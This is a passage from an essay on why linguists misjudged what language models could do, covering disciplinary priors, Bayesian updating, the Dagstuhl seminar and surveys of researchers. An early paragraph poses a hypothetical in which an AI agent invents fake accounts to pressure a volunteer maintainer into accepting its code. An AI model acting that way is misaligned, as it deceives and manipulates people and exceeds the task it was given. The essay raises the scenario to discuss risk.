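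Synthetic text is harder to measure, because most of it carries no label. The 2021 paper warned that developers would end up training models on the output of earlier ones. In a 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Jennifer Culbertson and her co-authors cite an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues did this on purpose. Over successive generations, the models produced common sentences too often and eventually wrote strings that no person would. Commercial models have kept improving, so developers have evidently avoided this deterioration so far.

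Before ChatGPT existed, Bender and her co-authors warned that people would trust such programs too much. Since August 2025 several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to a relative's suicide. A court may reject these allegations, but they describe people who trusted a program as they would trust a person.

Those who argued from AI capabilities were right that the models would improve a lot. Bowman had expected upheavals in fields such as medicine and law to take "many years or decades", and less than five years after his paper an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances. The warnings about accidents and loss of control are harder to check, because the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of how likely one is.

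But a hypothetical danger can still be realistic, and this one doesn't require a digital mind. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a program that acts through other software, to get some code accepted into a shared software project. If the volunteer in charge refuses, the program might create fake accounts to pressure them, because that makes acceptance more likely. In 2021 Bender and her co-authors had imagined extremists using a language model to fill a forum with invented supporters, but in this case the program would invent them without anyone asking it to.

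## Did disciplinary assumptions cause the misjudgements?

Bowman trained as a linguist and Bender teaches linguistics, yet they reached almost opposite views of how to talk about language models, so training in linguistics does not determine a person's opinion. It may still explain a pattern in the failed predictions. Linguists mostly went wrong by saying that a whole class of programs could not do something, and some of them had learned early in their careers that it was impossible.

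A disciplinary prior is how strongly a researcher's training in a field leads them to believe a claim before they see new evidence. A student who learned in a first syntax course that *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* refutes statistical accounts of grammar might still be almost certain, decades later, that predicting words cannot lead to knowledge of grammar. Such a prior isn't necessarily a fault, since nobody can examine every question afresh, and for most of the 20th century word-prediction programs gave such a student little reason to reconsider.

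### How a strong prior delays agreement

In an example with invented numbers, two researchers consider the claim that a program can learn English grammar by predicting words. One was taught as a student that it can't, and gives the claim a probability of 1%. The other has no opinion and gives it 50%. Both then read about an experiment whose result is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should multiply their odds by ten. The first researcher's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The second's rise from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91%.

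Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 82. More results of the same kind close it again:

| Results so far | Starts at 50% | Starts at 1% | Rules the claim out by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| One | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Two | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| Three | 99.9% | 91% | 0% |

The last column is for someone who defines grammar as knowledge that only a human mind can have. This person starts at zero, and ten times zero is zero, so evidence never changes their view. Callegari and Simonsen come close to this position when they say that language models lack competence in the human sense because they did not acquire language as people do. If competence has to come from human learning, no test score can show that a model has it.

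The table holds only if the results are independent. Three studies of GPT-2 would share any quirks of that model, so they would count for less than three independent studies. The table also holds only for researchers who accept the factor of ten. A researcher who thinks a network is just as likely to get the result without knowing any grammar, by using a shortcut, will use a factor of one, and no amount of such evidence will change their estimate.

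### The argument of 1957

If Chomsky's argument against word prediction caused the mistakes, they should come mainly from people who accepted it. Of the six predictions that clearly failed, the first was Chomsky's own claim of 1957. Three later ones fit this explanation, two from the 2023 *New York Times* essay and one from Roni Katzir, who said the distinction between unlikely and ungrammatical sentences is foreign to language models. The other two don't. Church had already helped to start the statistical revival when he wrongly expected a return to rules, and Bender and Koller relied on a theory of meaning that isn't based on universal grammar. Three predictions from two sets of authors are consistent with a strong prior but too few to establish one.

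Some critics are much surer that disciplinary assumptions were to blame. In *Language Models Model Language* (2025), Borchmann, a researcher at the software company Snowflake, writes that linguists' objections "reveal more about current linguistic dogma than about the capabilities of LLMs". Borchmann thinks that linguists who demand an account of syntax or access to meaning are applying standards from disputed theories. On this view, they are defending a paradigm against the evidence that the models provide.

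Borchmann would start instead from Witold Mańczak, a Polish linguist who died in 2016. Mańczak defined language as everything that people say and write, and thought frequency of use was the main force shaping it. The Latin verb *ambulare*, "to walk", wore down to *aller* in French and *andare* in Italian because people used it so often. The rarer sense, describing a horse's gait, kept a fuller form in French, *ambler*. Mańczak also held that linguists must check an analysis by building something with it, as chemists confirmed that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen by making water from them. Borchmann thinks language models pass this test and generative grammar never has.

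The test is a fair challenge, and close to Chesi's demand that generative linguists write their theories down and score them. But the definition protects Borchmann's conclusion from contrary evidence, as the last column of the table protects the opposite conclusion. If language is the text that people produce, a good predictor of text is a good model of language, whatever we discover about children or brains. Mańczak's complaint that generativists had not written a grammar of even one real language is also partly out of date. Hao notes that computational linguists have worked out the structure of thousands of sentences in several formal grammars, including a version of Minimalism.

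### One word for different things

People who disagree may also be answering different questions. For Chomsky, a language is a system in a speaker's mind, and for Mańczak it is a body of speech and text. The engineers who named language models needed only a corpus. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) rejects the view that large models could be the culmination of linguistics' long move from formal systems to language in use, and a chance to study language "as is". This is partly because it is often a stretch to call the material natural language, as with the trace of steps through which a model may arrive at an answer.

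In July 2025, 40 scholars spent a week on such questions at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German castle that hosts computer science seminars. In *Linguistics and Language Models*, the organisers, Rogers, Schneider and Webber, describe a thought experiment by one of the working groups. Twins called Avery and Blake grow up apart. Avery learns an ordinary language, and Blake learns one with counting rules that linguists would call impossible. Brain scans show the usual language processing in Avery and something different in Blake. The group disagreed about whether Blake doesn't speak a natural language or the neuroscientists were wrong about how to recognise one. Another scan wouldn't settle this, because they disagreed about what a scan can show.

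A second group, which called its topic "post-cephalopod" language understanding, returned to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. Bender and Koller allow that a system could get some grounding from pictures. The group objected that models usually turn pictures into abstract symbols too, and that if manipulating symbols from text does not amount to meaning, it isn't obvious why manipulating symbols from pictures should. They proposed treating understanding as a match between language and a system's internal representations. They also treated it as a matter of degree, so a cleaning robot understands a little. They expected anyone who rejected this view to raise a new objection each time an old one was met.

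Different definitions of "understand" explain why people on both sides talk past each other, and why some of the best-known claims could never be proved wrong. They explain the failed predictions less well. For example, GPT-3 correctly completed *Three plus five equals*, and its answer is right however "understand" is defined.

### Hao's account

Hao, who argued that language models refute Chomsky's 1957 wording but not his point, thinks neither side can win this debate on its merits because their frameworks are incommensurable. The historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend used this idea in 1962 to explain some disputes in science. Incommensurable frameworks have different concepts and different rules about evidence, so there is no neutral standard for choosing between them. In terms of the example above, the researchers disagree about the factor of ten.

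One of Hao's examples concerns the mistakes children make. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, who tested how children form questions, argued that hearing correct sentences can add rules to a child's grammar but would not necessarily make the child drop a wrong rule. This problem is central if knowing a language means judging which sentences are well formed. It barely arises for a language model taking a minimal-pair test, because the model can pass without rejecting the wrong rule, as long as it assigns lower probability to the sentences that follow it.

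Another example is the pair *Will the subjects who will act as controls be paid?* and *Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?* The second sentence comes from the word-order rule, which moves the wrong *will*. Hao argues that language models have no notion of movement, so nobody should expect them to make this mistake, and that their avoiding it is therefore not evidence for or against universal grammar.

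Here I think Hao goes too far. The networks that Yedetore's team trained on speech to children made word-order mistakes with questions, so success on such a test is not automatic, and both camps can learn from the result. The camps may also be able to agree on an experiment, which they could hardly do if their frameworks were truly incommensurable. At Dagstuhl, a group that included Futrell's co-author Mahowald took up the objection of Tim Hunter, who had asked for a fairer comparison between possible and impossible languages, and found a design that both sides might accept. In *Pick the book on the table up*, *up* comes right after the whole phrase *the book on the table*. Researchers could create an artificial English that puts it four words after the verb, whatever the phrases are, and compare how well a network learns each version.

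Hao's second argument is about the aim of generative linguists, which Hao calls the "explanatory telos", from the Greek word for a goal. In Hao's view, they assume that the only purpose of their work is to explain language to one another. Chomsky set this standard in opposition to predecessors who, he thought, described patterns without explaining them. Kodner and colleagues later even denied that research by companies is science, arguing that companies want profit and scientists want understanding.

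Hao answers that no science succeeds through explanation alone. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that the theory of microbes succeeded in 19th-century France partly because it was useful to doctors, public health officials and colonial authorities. Generative grammar also had useful patrons. In the 1960s American defence spending paid for new university departments and for research grants with few conditions, and much of the money that supported early generative work at MIT was meant for machine translation. This funding stopped completely once the government required military spending to have a military use. In one documented case, the Ford Foundation refused to fund generative research on the grounds that generative linguists had cut themselves off from the world outside linguistics.

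Hao also thinks that the aim itself encourages vagueness. An explanation feels better when it is simple, and a linguist can make one simpler by leaving out steps and awkward data. This is a plausible answer to Chesi's question of why the field never wrote its theories down in full, but Hao has no measurements to show that generative linguists leave out more than other scientists do. The same incentive might help explain the failed predictions. A field that rewards elegant explanations does not punish a wrong forecast about a machine, and the *New York Times* essay reported no test of its own example on ChatGPT.

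Hao asks why Piantadosi waited until 2023 to declare Chomsky's approach refuted, when OpenAI had publicised GPT-2's fluent text in 2019. Hao's answer is that the ideas had not changed much, but companies had by then turned them into a commercial success. Abney in 1996, Pereira in 2000 and Norvig in 2011 had already pointed to the practical success of statistical methods as a reason to take them seriously.

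This is partly true. Much of Piantadosi's evidence about grammar, such as GPT-2's score on SyntaxGym, did not depend on ChatGPT. But the programs had improved enormously, and GPT-2 could hardly have written the story about ants that opens his paper. The timing would also make sense without social pressure. The sceptic in the table is undecided after two results and nearly convinced after three, so evidence that builds up gradually can produce what looks like a sudden conversion.

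Hao argues that generative linguists need allies more than they need rigour. Hao points to economists, whose most detailed models exist because the American central bank needs them, and to social questions that linguists already help with, such as discrimination and the pronouns of non-binary people. This is sensible advice about how a field survives, but it doesn't bear on whether the field's claims are true.

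### Sour grapes

A less polite version of the same charge is that engineers built machines that talk with almost no help from linguists, so linguists say the machines don't really talk. Bender is an obvious target, because much of her research was on grammars that linguists write by hand, an approach that statistical methods displaced.

Bender's published positions answer much of the charge that she criticised language models to protect linguistics. She did not object to their use in speech recognisers, although they had displaced hand-written rules there decades earlier. She also criticises face-matching software, where linguists had no professional interest at stake, and not all her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper were linguists. Still, she has a stake in how her field defines its purpose. In 2024 she argued that ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, is not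 an AI conference, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published a reply.

The other side has stakes as well. Snowflake sells AI products, Bowman joined Anthropic, and Aaronson was working at OpenAI when he defended ChatGPT. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers from several fields, including linguistics, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The 16% who said that creating intelligent technology was one of their research goals were more likely than the rest to call current systems intelligent. Those who study technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly that these systems are intelligent. Both associations were modest, and the cause could run either way, because someone who thinks that intelligent machines are possible has more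 reason to try to build one.

Knowing someone's motive doesn't tell us whether their argument is sound. Bender's doubt that GPT-3 could add was mistaken, and her claim that English is unrepresentative of other languages was correct, whatever her motives were.

### People who do not fit

The survey by Højer and colleagues suggests that training in generative grammar was not the main source of doubt. About 86% of computational linguists disagreed that current systems are intelligent, although they work with the models and many of them never adopted Chomsky's programme. Across all respondents, 29% agreed, and cognitive scientists were among the least sceptical, with about 45% agreeing. This is an indirect test, because the question was about intelligence and not grammar.

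Differences by seniority fit better with the idea that prior beliefs shaped researchers' judgements. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that the systems were intelligent, compared with fewer than half of the students. Long training may have made the senior researchers harder to persuade. They may also have seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come and go, which gave them evidence that students lacked.

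Resnik, the most systematic critic of Futrell and Mahowald, is another awkward case. In his Dagstuhl talk he compared faith in language models as models of the mind to Chomskyan linguistics. He thinks both look for one elegant solution to a problem that nature solved messily, by reusing whatever was already there, so his doubts cannot come from loyalty to generative grammar. They come partly from how biologists choose animals to study. Cancer researchers use mice and heart researchers use rats because they already know that the relevant biology is similar to ours. Resnik sees no comparable independent reason to expect findings about a network to hold for people.

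Resnik was also one of several linguists connected with the University of Maryland who contributed to the 2026 discussion. The university's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026) lists four commentaries under the heading "Critiques of 'optimism'". The critics' reasons differ, which weakens the case that a shared department gave them shared assumptions. Jeff Lidz and Katherine Howitt think formal theory still explains children's learning better, and Tripp objects on political grounds. Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips mostly want to supplement language models with psychological models.

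Linguists who expected statistical learning to work have a better but mixed record. Futrell and Mahowald write that a connectionist of the 1980s, who believed that neural networks could explain the mind, could look at today's models and say "I knew it could work!" A generative linguist could not easily say the same. The usage-based linguist Adele Goldberg called her Dagstuhl talk "Count me impressed". She reported that a version of GPT-2 reproduced English speakers' gradual shift from *uncles and aunts* to *aunts and uncles*, even after her team removed closely related phrases from its training text.

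The connectionists, however, had been just as stubborn as the generativists. They stayed confident for decades while their networks kept failing to reproduce the mistakes children make with verbs. A strong prior makes a researcher slow to change, and whether this looks wise afterwards depends on which claim the researcher started with. The usage-based tradition does not lead everyone to the same verdict either. In a 2026 commentary, Bunzeck and colleagues deny that language models are usage-based, because the models find patterns in text without using language to interact with anyone.

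The explanation also has to cover engineers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote in 2019 of a "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power beat methods with human knowledge built in, and this became a disciplinary assumption too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, remarked in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott warned in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a very large model briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald think this pessimism about simple explanations is partly responsible for the distance between those who build language models and those who study language.

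Such pessimism can mislead people too. The researchers who decoded the board position from Othello-GPT found a simpler code than one might have expected. In 2025 Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Mahowald changed the internal states of language models and found that related English constructions with a filler and a gap share some mechanisms, much as syntacticians had proposed. Nobody has explained a whole large model in this way, so Hendrycks and Hiscott may yet be right about whole models. But a linguist who had fully accepted the bitter lesson would not have looked for the shared mechanisms.

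Professional forecasters, who had no theory of language to defend, also underestimated progress. Strong priors therefore seem to explain the kind of mistakes linguists made better than why they made mistakes at all. Many people expected too little of these programs, but only those arguing from first principles claimed that the programs could never do a particular task.

### Seminars, workshops and journal rules

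Linguists have begun to discuss their disagreements in an organised way. The Dagstuhl group on the goals of linguistic theory agreed that the field should explain patterns of language, but some members doubted whether social and political influences on usage belong at its core. The group found the models impressive but had no agreed method for judging them as theories. About a dozen participants volunteered to organise follow-up work. The organisers had invited computational linguists, engineers and cognitive scientists, so the week is weak evidence of what a typical syntactician or field linguist thinks.

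*Large Language Models for Linguistics*, by Levshina and Nicole Katzir (not the Roni Katzir who replied to Piantadosi), is the call for papers for a workshop planned for the 2026 meeting of Societas Linguistica Europaea, the European linguistics society. They wanted to discuss what the models mean for linguistic theory, how the models' writing differs from people's, and how to serve languages with little text. On ethics, they looked for a position between colleagues who reject generative AI entirely, because of copyright, bias and environmental damage, and others who treat it as just another tool.

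They also asked how linguists should talk about the models, but they had partly decided the answer. Their call describes it as an error to say that a model "understands", "learns" or "thinks", and says that linguists should challenge such language. Researchers who think that networks learn grammar would defend "learns", and many engineers use "learn" as a technical term for adjusting parameters.

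By late 2026 linguists were also arguing about the use of AI in everyday academic work. *Linguists don't agree about AI* (Deal 2026) lists practices that divide the field, including putting AI-generated text in papers, job applications and letters of recommendation, and asking chatbots about a topic or for references. Amy Rose Deal, a linguist at Berkeley, wrote that people had disputed even the observation that linguists disagree, and that everyone who did so was strongly in favour of AI.

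Journals now require authors to declare how they used AI. *Language*, a leading journal in the field, asks for the name and version of the tool, the dates of use where possible and a full description of its use. Deal compares this to American labels on genetically modified food, which have little effect if they are too small to notice. A declaration that fills a section is harder to miss, and Deal warns that "some linguists are going to judge you very negatively". Some of those linguists are powerful, so their disapproval is a serious risk for a junior scholar.

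Linguists may already be using language models more than they admit. *Initial indications of generative AI writing in linguistics research publications* covers 26,010 abstracts that leading linguistics journals published from 2020 to 2024. Twelve words typical of AI writing became 28% more frequent in 2024, with no such rise in earlier years. Word counts cannot identify which authors used a chatbot, and some people may have picked up the words from reading. If linguists have something to lose by admitting that they use AI, though, their public statements are an unreliable guide to what they do, and perhaps to what they think of the models.

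### What nobody asked

The evidence for disciplinary assumptions comes almost entirely from people who chose to write articles, essays and commentaries, who are likely to have stronger opinions than their colleagues. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers covers the engineering side. Højer's team recruited through mailing lists and social media, so its respondents were also volunteers, mostly academics in Europe and North America. In July 2025, LINGUIST List's *Do you use AI tools in research and academia?* (2025) invited people who work on language in society to take a survey, but that is one subfield, and the title refers to use of the tools, not to what the models can do.

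Sociologists have studied their own response to AI more closely than linguists have. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025) reports surprisingly few differences in use or attitudes between sociologists who call themselves computational researchers and those who don't. Trust in the output was low regardless of expertise. A similar result among linguists would count against the idea that their scholarly tradition determines their opinion of language models.

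A useful survey would take a random sample of linguists, record which tradition they trained in, and ask them for probabilities on predictions with deadlines, such as whether a program will pass a given test of grammar within three years. Repeating the survey would show who changed their minds and how quickly. It would have been most informative to start before GPT-3, when generative and usage-based linguists would have had to make predictions without knowing the outcome. If they were asked now what they expected in 2019, their answers would be influenced by what has happened since.
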